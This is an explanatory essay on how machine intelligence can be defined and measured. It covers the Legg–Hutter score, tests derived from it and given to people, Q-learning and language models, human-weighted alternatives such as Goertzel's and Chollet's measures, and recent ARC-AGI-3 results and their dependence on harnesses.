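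For somebody who wants to win, subtracting the cost makes more sense. Suppose each point is worth a dollar and computing costs 0.01 cents per second. Ignoring the cost of training, MC-AIXI-CTW wins 25 cents per round and uses 0.025 cents of computing, which is much better than the simple player's 10 cents. If a point is worth only a tenth of a cent, MC-AIXI-CTW's computing costs as much as it wins, and the simple player is the better choice. The right ranking depends on what the goal is worth to the user and what she pays for computing, and neither is a property of the agent. This supports Legg and Hutter's decision to leave cost out of their definition, but it also means users can't choose an agent from the score alone.

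### Large trained predictors

A more recent idea is to do most of the computation for prediction once, during training. A neural network can learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture without being given a list of hypotheses. Suppose it trains on records of the Two Coins Game, half of them with fair coins and half with the 9-to-1 coins. For each toss, the network assigns probabilities to the possible results, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. After a single toss of two heads, the coins are biased with probability 0.76, so the chance of two heads on the next toss is 0.68. Predicting 0.68 gives the lowest average penalty, so successful training will push the network toward it.

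Genewein and colleagues cite Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) as showing that this method could in principle reach the universal prior, given a large enough network and varied enough training data. In another 2026 paper, Genewein and other colleagues argue that training a language model on internet text can be seen as approximating the same thing with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale.

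Planning could also require less computation. Genewein and colleagues credit Catt and colleagues (2023) and Kim and Lee (2026) with showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. Roughly, an agent that can predict its own later actions can estimate the reward that follows each option without searching through every alternative.

These results hold in the limit, and much remains unproved for any existing system. They assume that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it. Internet text is not a random sample from all computable environments, and nobody has shown how close a model trained on it comes to the universal prior. Low error on text also doesn't establish that a model can predict the results of its own actions, which it must do to plan. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far fine-tuning with rewards implicitly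 teaches today's models to make decisions, or how far the planning software built around them fills the gap. They list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as practical weaknesses, and call the theoretical arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

They also say that the theory of AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI. People use language models because they help with particular tasks, but their usefulness is not evidence of a high Legg–Hutter score. Estimating that score would require testing the models in environments drawn from its definition.

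## Tests built from the definition, given to people and programs

Nobody can compute an agent's Legg–Hutter score, but researchers can estimate it by testing the agent in a sample of environments. They have given such tests to people and learning programs, and have tested language models on related puzzles. Some useful agents did badly, but this counts against the definition only if the definition itself caused the low scores, rather than the simplifications used to turn it into a test or too small a sample of environments.

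### Making the score measurable

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast, that an examiner could stop at any time and still get a score. More time would make the score more accurate. Legg and Hutter's formula isn't such a test, because it adds up scores from infinitely many environments, each of which goes on forever, and weights them by *K*, which no program can compute.

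A finite sample of environments and a limit on the number of cycles remove the two infinities. In place of *K*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use a variant of a measure by Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt^{\max}(\mu, n) := \min_{p}\Big\{\, l(p) + \log \big(\text{longest response time of } p \text{ in the first } n \text{ cycles}\big) \Big\}$$

The minimum is over all programs *p* that produce the environment μ, and response time is counted in computing steps. With logarithms to base 2, a 40-bit program that needs up to 1,024 steps to respond counts as 50 bits. An environment that takes years to respond has such high complexity that it will almost never appear in a test.

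Many environments drawn in this way would be useless for a test because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore add two conditions. An environment must be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random averages zero. It must also be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the agent can still affect its rewards within a limited number of cycles.

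One of their examples has three cells, each with a button. Each cycle, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of the cells, in one of four equally likely arrangements. The reward is 1 for pressing the button in the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's cell, and 0 for the empty cell. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is, so an agent that always presses the first button averages 0.5. Always pressing the second or always pressing the third averages −0.25, and pressing at random averages 0. An agent that always presses the button in the white ball's cell averages 1.

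These conditions make a short test more informative, but the test no longer samples from all computable environments. Reward-sensitivity rules out Hutter's heaven and hell, and also ordinary draughts, because draughts has positions where a player will lose whatever she does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25.

The score also becomes the average reward per cycle instead of the total. If the total could never exceed 1, as Legg and Hutter require, the average after 1,000 cycles could be at most 0.001, and every agent's average would approach zero as the test went on.

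Unlike Legg and Hutter, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe take speed into account. They argue that ignoring it makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because an exhaustive search would qualify however long it took. According to their slides, the agent gets a fixed period of time in each environment rather than a fixed number of moves, so a fast agent has more chances to explore and to use what it finds. A fast agent could exploit the time limit by acting at random until it happened to be ahead and then doing nothing, so they designed a way of averaging rewards that is robust to this strategy. The test also adapts the complexity of its environments to the agent's level, since an examiner who knows nothing about an agent can't choose a suitable level in advance.

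Counting speed also brings the score closer to usefulness, because an agent that took years over each move would never get past its first.

### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people and to a standard learning program. This version did not adapt to the player or count speed. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

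Each environment was a set of cells connected by possible moves. Two characters called Good and Evil moved through it, both repeating the same sequence of moves from their own starting cells. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see all the cells, but had to work out which character was which and where Good would go next. There were seven environments, with three to nine cells. The smallest allowed 20 moves and the largest 80. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues expected a person to take about 20 minutes to make all 350 moves across the seven environments. On the screen, the cells were coloured squares and the characters were neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have identified Evil.

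The program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The value includes the next reward and a discounted estimate of later rewards, so the program looks further ahead than the basic learner that Legg and Hutter compared with Deep Blue. In this test it looked only a little further, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues weighted each reward at 0.35 times the one before. A reward three moves later therefore counted only about 4 per cent as much.

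People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), and neither did significantly better at any size of environment. A 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 0.05 in people's favour to about 0.09 in Q-learning's. A large human lead on these tasks is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a small one.

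Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed. People and Q-learning both tended to earn less when the sequence was more complex, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.44 respectively. The scores therefore reflected difficulty, but they did not separate people from Q-learning, a program that the test's designers "do not consider very intelligent". They concluded that the test was not general enough to place people and machines on the same scale.

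Some of the set-up favoured the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on environments of this kind and kept the best one, while the people had no such preparation. But a longer test would not necessarily have helped the people, because they found some of the harder patterns very difficult and Q-learning usually improves when it has many more moves than it had here.

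Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect the real problem is how the test weights environments. A universal distribution gives most weight to very simple patterns, and they argue that this makes rich interaction impossible even in complex environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already noted that environments containing other intelligent agents have a probability of almost zero. If people did badly because of this weighting, the problem is in the definition.

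The trial can't establish that, because it didn't sample from a universal distribution. The connections between cells were random, Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and the method for generating environments could not produce every computable one. Shane Legg and Joel Veness, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspect that the random structure of these environments suits algorithms better than people. The result also doesn't hold for every simple learning task. Ruge and colleagues (2018) found that 85 people learned more efficiently than Q-learning on a task with four stimuli and four possible responses. Seven environments of one kind are too few to show how people and Q-learning would compare in general.

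A more faithful test might still give people a modest score, as Legg and Hutter thought possible because the brain is so specialised. The trial is consistent with this, but is weak evidence for it. A doctoral student knows a language, how offices work and what other people are likely to want, and none of this helps her follow a symbol around coloured squares. Yet this knowledge is most of the reason people would rather have her help than Q-learning's. If people scored low on a faithful test for this reason, the mismatch between their score and their usefulness would come from the definition, under which being well adapted to one particular world adds hardly anything to the score.

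### Environments made from random programs

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the definition with a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate random bits until the bits form a complete program in a very small programming language, and the program serves as the environment. Each additional bit halves the chance that a particular program comes up, so the sampling itself gives short programs more weight. The score is then the average reward over *N* sampled programs:

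$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) := \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here the value is the total reward the agent collects in one trial with program *p<sub>i</sub>*. Nobody has to calculate an environment's complexity, which saves a lot of computing. An earlier test required running more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

The language, BF, has eight instructions, and Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces a random symbol. In an invented example, the program `,..` reads the agent's action and outputs it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. If actions range from 0 to 4 and rewards are scaled to between −100 and 100, an agent that always sends 4 receives a reward of 100 in every cycle.

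One extra bit in each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, and the test runs every program both ways. In the reversed version of the example, an agent that always sends 4 earns −100 per cycle, so its average over the two versions is zero. An agent that learns from its rewards would come to send 4 in one version and 0 in the other.

The same cancellation applies to every agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards. Such an agent behaves the same way in both versions, so its expected rewards in the two cancel out. Deep Blue, the fixed mail filter and a pocket calculator would all have an expected AIQ of exactly zero, the same as an agent that acts at random. A larger sample of environments would not change this, because the test gives every goal the same weight as its opposite. The Legg–Hutter score nearly does the same, since reversing the rewards usually makes an environment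 only slightly more complex. These useful tools therefore score low mainly because of the definition.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, all of them programs, mostly with 10,000 sampled environments per test. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

| Agent | How it works |
|---|---|
| Random | Chooses every action at random |
| Freq | Tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations |
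| Q(0) | Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q-learning |
| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | The approximation of AIXI that learned to play small games |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried to fix this but failed. The other agents kept their order. An agent's rank can therefore depend on the length of the trial, and a person who needs help soon might do better with an agent that ranks lower on the long test.

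More computing improved MC-AIXI's score. The score rose consistently when the agent simulated more possible futures before each move. Using more of its recent history also helped, up to a depth of 8. Beyond that the gains seemed to stop, but the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

Tiny environments also made up less of the test than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's figures would suggest. After Legg and Veness discarded programs that were pointless or ran too long, almost 40 per cent of those left had 10 symbols or fewer. Each symbol is roughly three bits, so more than 60 per cent of the environments were longer than about 30 bits. Many programs with 30 symbols already seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

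The choice of reference machine could have spoiled the ranking, as it does with a dogmatic prior. Legg and Veness expected the choice to matter, because a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They tried versions of BF with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols, and also swapped the order of the reward and the observation. The results were qualitatively the same. This is good evidence that an ordinary machine can give a sensible ranking, but all these versions are closely related. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one basic machine, though they take some encouragement from its being the first one they tried.

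"Sensible" here means that the agents the researchers already considered more intelligent scored higher. Nobody wanted any of the sampled tasks done, so the ranking is not evidence about usefulness. A high scorer has learned to get reward from small random programs in one language. That ability would be valuable if it carried over to people's problems, but the test doesn't measure whether it does.

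### Finding the program behind a sequence

Language models are hard to test over 100,000 cycles, so researchers have instead given them sequences and asked for a short program or formula that produces each one. The length of a correct answer is an upper limit on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, apart from a constant that depends on the language used to write it.

Such tests are older than the Legg–Hutter score. In the C-test of 1998, people had to continue series of letters whose complexity a computer had calculated. One of the easier series is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where two patterns alternate and the answer is g. According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, people's C-test scores correlated highly with their scores on an IQ test. But in 2003, Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical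 IQ tests, which made a high score on this kind of test seem weaker evidence of general intelligence.

These tests also leave out exploration and planning, which the Legg–Hutter score measures, because the sequence doesn't respond to the agent's actions.

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of numbers and asked for the shortest program that would print each one. One sequence has 74 numbers, including a run that rises in threes from 110 and another that rises in fives from 182. It takes 592 bits to write out in full, but a program that describes the runs takes 320. The standard compression program gzip, which relies mainly on repetition, doesn't shorten it.

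The test used real recordings of speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA, as well as synthetic sequences from randomly generated programs. Yoran and colleagues also trained their own models, called SeqCoder, on up to a million pairs of synthetic sequences and the programs that produced them. The table gives the percentage of sequences for which a model's program printed exactly the right numbers:

| Model | 8-bit audio | DNA | Text | Synthetic |
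|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 |

Even these figures overstate how well the two general models did. Yoran and colleagues checked samples of their correct programs and found that more than 95 per cent of those for real data just spelled out the input. GPT-4o's correct programs were on average between 1.3 and 1.9 times as long as the same data compressed with gzip, partly because the test measured the programs after compressing them with gzip, which is not designed for short pieces of code. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o overall.

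By this measure, gzip is better than GPT-4o, although gzip can't answer a question or correct a letter. The mismatch arises because the approximation reduces intelligence to compressing short sequences. SeqCoder's score on synthetic sequences was misleading for a different reason, and greatly overstated how well it could compress other data. Its correct programs for those sequences were only 0.56 times as long as gzip's versions, but it failed on nearly all the real data. A narrow set of environments is enough to explain this, because SeqCoder had trained on sequences from the same generator as the synthetic test.

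### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, present a related test as a measure of progress toward superintelligence. The name alludes to ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. For the main ranking, they gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

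where ρ<sub>1</sub> is the share of sequences for which the model gives a correct formula that captures a pattern. The share ρ<sub>2</sub> is for correct answers that only list the positions of the 1s, and ρ<sub>3</sub> is for answers that copy the sequence. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the answers are simple compared with the sequences.

ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, at 0.042. It reproduced all 100 sequences, but only by listing positions, and its δ was 0.419. Claude 3.5 found real formulas for six sequences, more than any other model, but got 80 wrong and scored 0.033. Several models copied every sequence and scored 0.007 or 0.008. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got every sequence wrong and scored zero.

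Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around people. The zero scores are weak evidence for this. ChatGPT-4o also scored zero, while its smaller version, ChatGPT-4o-Mini, copied all 100 sequences correctly. In Yoran and colleagues' test, GPT-4o reproduced between 36 and 84 per cent of real sequences of 128 numbers, mostly by copying them, so it could surely have copied at least one short string of zeros and ones. More likely, the models that scored zero attempted formulas and failed, and the scoring rule ranks a failed attempt below a copy.

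Copying can also be the right answer, because most binary strings have no program much shorter than a copy. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 500 strings of any given length have a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. But a model that always copies can't score above 0.01.

The top score of 1.000 went to a joint entry for AIXI and two methods that Hernández-Espinosa's colleague Hector Zenil and others use to estimate complexity. One method runs a huge number of tiny programs and records which strings they produce, and the other breaks a longer string into pieces and combines the results for each piece. The paper says these methods "would achieve perfect scores" and excel by design. They also supply the complexity estimates in the scoring formula, so ranking first isn't independent evidence that they are more intelligent than a language model.

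Language models did much better when the test included sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues leave these sequences out of the main ranking because they think the models reproduce the formulas from their training data. This is reasonable for a test of abstraction, but it makes the score a worse guide to usefulness, because a person who needs a formula can use it just as well whether the model reproduced it or worked it out. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that a system could excel at SuperARC and still lack common sense, social intelligence and goal-directed behaviour.

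A low SuperARC score does not imply a low Legg–Hutter score, because the test involves no rewards and no actions other than answering. The mismatch between SuperARC scores and usefulness comes mostly from the approximation and the scoring rule. A test closer to the definition would put a language model in environments that respond to its actions and give it time to learn from the rewards.

Neither paper tests a model released in 2026. Yoran and colleagues used models from 2024 and opened a public leaderboard for later ones. The first version of SuperARC appeared by April 2025, and the newest models in the published version date from late 2025. The low scores are therefore poor evidence of how well current models would do, even at finding short programs for sequences.

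## Measures weighted toward the human world

Several researchers have kept the form of the Legg–Hutter score but changed its weights, so that environments people care about count for more. Their measures still multiply an agent's value in each environment by a weight, *w*, and add up the results:

$$\Upsilon_w(\pi) := \sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

In Legg and Hutter's version, *w* is 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. Different weights can reverse a ranking even though neither agent has changed. Take Deep Blue and the basic learner in three environments, with invented figures. In a 20-bit button game, the learner earns 0.01 and Deep Blue earns nothing. In 300-bit chess, Deep Blue earns 1 and the learner nothing. In a 300-bit version of the mail environment, Deep Blue earns nothing and the learner earns 0.6, because it gets many of the early messages wrong. The last two columns give the agents' scores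 under three sets of weights:

| Whose weights | Button game | Chess | Mail | Deep Blue | Basic learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−91</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−91</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−91</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| IBM in 1997 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| A household | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

The learner ranks first under the universal weights because of a button game that nobody cares about. Deep Blue ranks first under IBM's weights, while the household's weights favour the learner for sorting mail. If only chess and mail count, Deep Blue leads whenever chess has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. Because the ranking depends on the weights, a measure of this kind needs a principled way to choose them, and researchers have proposed several.

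### Separate weights for worlds and goals

Universal weights hardly distinguish between sorting somebody's mail correctly and doing the opposite. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed two measures that can tell them apart. He wanted to combine some universality with some specialisation to particular environments and goals, as people and practical AI systems do. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the first measure, pragmatic general intelligence, as

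$$\Pi(\pi) := \sum_{\mu,\, g,\, T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here μ is only the world, without a goal, and ν(μ) is its probability. A goal, *g*, is a function that turns a history into a reward, and γ is the weight of that goal in that world. *T* is an interval of time, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect during it. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of that length, and 0 otherwise. For example, it makes sense to judge a chess player over a whole game but not over a single move. The agent also receives the goal as an input, so it doesn't have to work out the goal from rewards alone.

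The separate weight for goals greatly raises the scores of fixed tools. The mail filter always delivers genuine mail, while the learner starts the same way but reverses its behaviour if it earns nothing. If the goal people want and its opposite have equal weight, the filter scores 0.5 and the learner 0.75. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the filter scores 0.99 and the learner 0.995. The learner still ranks higher, but somebody who has to pay slightly more for it would be better off with the filter.

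Goertzel's formula does not specify the weights ν and γ. If all the weight were on winning at chess, Deep Blue would have a nearly maximal pragmatic general intelligence, although it would not ordinarily be called general. Goertzel therefore measures breadth separately, as the entropy of an agent's success across contexts. Breadth is 0 bits for an agent that succeeds in only one context, and 3 bits for one that does equally well in eight equally weighted contexts, even if it does only moderately well in each.

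His second measure also accounts for computing cost. If η(*Q*) is the probability that the agent uses *Q* units of computing resources, the efficient version is

$$\Pi_{\mathrm{Eff}}(\pi) := \sum_{\mu,\, g,\, T,\, Q} \frac{\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber call this way of counting resource use "seriously flawed" because very fast agents can rank first despite low rewards, as the simple rock-paper-scissors player did. Because the formula averages 1/*Q* rather than *Q*, it can also favor an agent that uses far more computing on average. Suppose two agents earn the same reward. One always uses 3 units of computing, and the other uses 1 unit half the time and 1,000 units the other half. The second agent's average of 1/*Q* is about 0.50 and the first's is 0.33,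 so the second ranks higher even though it uses about 167 times as much computing on average. Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives and balancing them against success, which avoids division.

The weights could come from Goertzel's "embodied communication prior". Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, measures how simple something is by how easily agents with bodies can communicate it to each other. Tying a shoelace might need a long program that describes hands and string, but a parent can show it to a child in a minute, so this prior would give tying shoelaces more weight than the universal prior does. Somebody would still have to specify the community of agents, what bodies they have and how they communicate.

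Goertzel (2021) doesn't think any single number can capture intelligence as a whole. He treats success at achieving goals as only one of several things to measure, so the dependence on ν and γ is less of a problem for him than for someone who wants a single ranking of all agents.

### Worlds with other agents in them

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) wanted weights that reflect the social world without copying human life. They liken using a universal distribution to designing intelligent agents for Mars, because on most reference machines the probability that an environment contains other agents is almost zero. They cite research in which children and chimpanzees dealt similarly well with space, quantities and causes, but the children dealt better with others.

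They call their proposal the Darwin–Wallace distribution. It starts with a base environment, μ, that has room for *m* agents with identical bodies. Both the environment and the agents initially have universal weights. Then the agents interact. At each step, an agent's average reward so far, *R*, which lies between −1 and 1, determines its probability of dying. One option is

$$d(R) = \frac{\delta(1-R)}{2} + \varepsilon$$

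where δ and ε are small positive numbers. New agents replace the dead ones. At each step there is also a fixed probability, *c*, that a new environment replaces the current one while the agents stay, so that agents can't survive by specialising in one environment. After *i* steps, some agents have become more probable than others. Their new probabilities, *q*, give the weight of an environment together with its inhabitants:

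$$p_{d,c,i}(\langle \mu, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m\rangle) := p_E(\mu) \times \prod_{j=1}^{m} q_{(d,c,i)}(\pi_j)$$

For example, let δ be 0.1 and ε be 0.001. An agent that always earns the maximum reward has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying at each step, and about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps. An agent whose average reward stays at zero has a 5.1 per cent chance of dying at each step, and about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving that long. Capable agents therefore accumulate, so an agent being tested is increasingly likely to meet them.

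This distribution makes social ability count for much more, but it needs many arbitrary choices: the number of agents and steps, the rates of death and replacement, and the two reference machines for environments and agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives infinitely many definitions of intelligence and that nobody can compute the distribution. They suggest approximating it with a series of tests, in which agents that did well at one level become part of the environments at the next. An agent might do poorly at a low level and still be more intelligent than one that did well there, so some agents would need another chance later.

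The other agents in these environments survive by collecting reward, and nothing makes their goals similar to human ones. If rewards are scarce, the most successful agents may be those that outwit the others, and people would not necessarily want that skill in a helper. Rewards that agents can share would encourage cooperation instead, so the designer still decides which kind of social ability the test favours.

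Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid imitating the environments in which people live. They argue that imitating them without a principled method would mean giving up on a formal definition that isn't centred on humans, and would be useless for measuring intelligence far beyond the human level. This is a good objection to weighting a universal measure toward the human world, but it matters less to somebody choosing an agent to work with people.

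### Games that people play

Games are easier to score than most human activities. Schaul and colleagues propose restricting the environments to games, which they say are "of obvious interest to a wide community of people, namely, gamers". Like Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, they count an environment's running time as part of its complexity. A computer opponent's program also adds to the complexity, so a game against a stronger opponent usually has less weight.

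Each agent gets a fixed amount of time, which it divides between learning and evaluation. It decides when to switch to evaluation and can't switch back. Rewards from the learning phase don't count, so exploring then doesn't lower the agent's score. The score is the average reward over the games the agent completes during evaluation. Using the average instead of the total stops an agent from gaining an advantage just by playing very fast.

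A game's weight depends on the language used to describe it. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition but only six lines in Ludi, a language for board games. Since every extra bit halves a game's weight, tic-tac-toe would count for enormously more in Ludi. In a language that could describe any program, hardly any valid programs would be games in a meaningful sense, so Schaul and colleagues prefer languages with a deliberate bias.

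They expect critics to object that most random games will be meaningless. They answer that this won't affect the ranking much, because every agent will fail the impossible games and every minimally intelligent agent will learn the trivial ones. This may be true, but it doesn't make the remaining games interesting to people. Gamers are interested in games that somebody designed and others enjoyed, and a random string in a game language will rarely describe one.

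*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong et al., 2026) bases its weights on people's actual choices. It defines the "Multiverse of Human Games" as all games people could create and enjoy, each weighted by how likely people are to create and spread it. It contrasts this with universal distributions, which give most of their weight to games nobody would build or enjoy. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the paper, so his work now includes a measure explicitly centred on humans.

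To sample from this distribution, Ying and colleagues started with about 7,500 popular games from app stores. They kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then used a language model to select the ones suitable for short tests. Another language model wrote simplified versions, and people tried these and asked for corrections. Each of 106 people played ten of the resulting 100 games, for two minutes per game, and seven AI models played all 100. The games paused every second while a model chose its next moves.

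The best model scored 8.5, where 100 is the median human score. The models usually took at least 12 times as long as people, and did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaved. On 30 to 40 per cent of the games, they scored less than 1 per cent of the human median.

The overall score is low partly because Ying and colleagues combine the results with a geometric mean, with each game's score limited to between 1 and 10,000. A model that matched people (100) on half of the games and got the minimum on the other half would score only 10, while an ordinary average would give it 50.5. A model with an overall score of 8.5 that got the minimum on 35 per cent of the games would typically have scored about 27 on the rest. The geometric mean therefore also acts as a kind of weighting, because it penalises complete failures very heavily. The models all date from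 2025, so these results are not good evidence about current ones.

Popularity is also a poor guide to what people want a machine to do. Someone who enjoys a puzzle game wants to play it herself, not have a program finish it for her. Game-based weights are therefore justified only if the abilities games require are also useful elsewhere. Ying and colleagues argue that they are, describing games as miniatures of real activities that people design partly to practise for the world. This is plausible for planning and memory. But the selection excluded games that take more than a few minutes or need a lot of game-specific knowledge, and much of the work people pay others to do requires specialised knowledge applied over long periods.

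### Skill in relation to experience

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different kind of measure in 2019. He argued that skill by itself says little about intelligence, because a designer can build it in or buy it with unlimited training. His measure asks how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$I := \operatorname*{Avg}_{t}\left[\omega_t\,\theta_t \sum_{C} p(C)\,\frac{D_{t,C}}{P_t + E_{t,C}}\right]$$

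The average is over a chosen range of tasks, *t*. For each task, θ is the level of skill the system must reach, and ω is the value of that skill. *C* is a possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p(C)* is its probability. *D* measures how far the task goes beyond what the training covered, *P* how much of the solution the system had at the start, and *E* how much relevant information it received in training.

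Suppose two bookkeeping programs reach the same skill at tasks with a difficulty, *D*, of 0.5. One started with little relevant knowledge and learned from a few examples, so *P* and *E* are both 0.1. The other has accounting rules built in and trained on thousands of past accounts, so *P* is 0.6 and *E* is 0.4. The fraction is 2.5 for the first program and 0.5 for the second, so the first is five times as intelligent by this measure. A shopkeeper who needs her accounts done would get the same help from either program, so she would choose the cheaper one.

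The first program would be more valuable if tax law changed, because it would need less retraining. Chollet's measure therefore tracks a kind of usefulness that matters when tasks are new or keep changing. It is much less relevant to routine work, where it doesn't matter whether an assistant already knew the answer.

Chollet wanted to compare people and machines fairly, using tasks that assume only knowledge people have from birth or early childhood. This includes knowing that objects persist and that some things act toward goals, as well as basic counting and geometry. His test, now called ARC-AGI, originally consisted of puzzles in which a few examples show how one coloured grid turns into another. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The tasks are weighted toward the human world because of the knowledge they assume, but people have no practical need for the solutions.

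### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and uses interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people without prior knowledge solved all 135 environments.

The score compares how many actions the AI and a person need to complete each level. The comparison is with the second-best of ten people who play for the first time:

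$$\text{level score} = \min\left\{1,\; \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right\}$$

If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much a model has to try out, regardless of how much it computes.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score was 0.37 per cent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 per cent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

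Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that this harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

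An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows that a model can do useful work and still rank low on a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by the model's low scores, because it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The model scored 7.8 per cent on the official test, but OpenAI got 38.3 per cent with settings that kept its earlier reasoning. OpenAI calls this a tripling, which implies a starting score nearer 13 per cent, so the two figures may not come from the same games. Even so, the low official score seems to be partly a result of the set-up.

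According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that settings available to all users are acceptable if testers report them and their cost. He still rules out harnesses built for this particular test. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known environment with a harness made for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize wants to exclude the intelligence of the harness's builders. A user who only needed to solve the known environment would have no reason to exclude it, just as IBM had no reason to discount the work of Deep Blue's engineers.

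The tasks are useless by design, because a test of how well models learn something new has to avoid familiar work. If people needed a task done, they would probably have written about it, and a model could have learned the solution from their texts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the environments as "never-before-seen" and aims for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". People also rarely need help with tasks they can do easily in a few minutes without training. A high score can indicate usefulness only if the ability to learn carries over to real problems.

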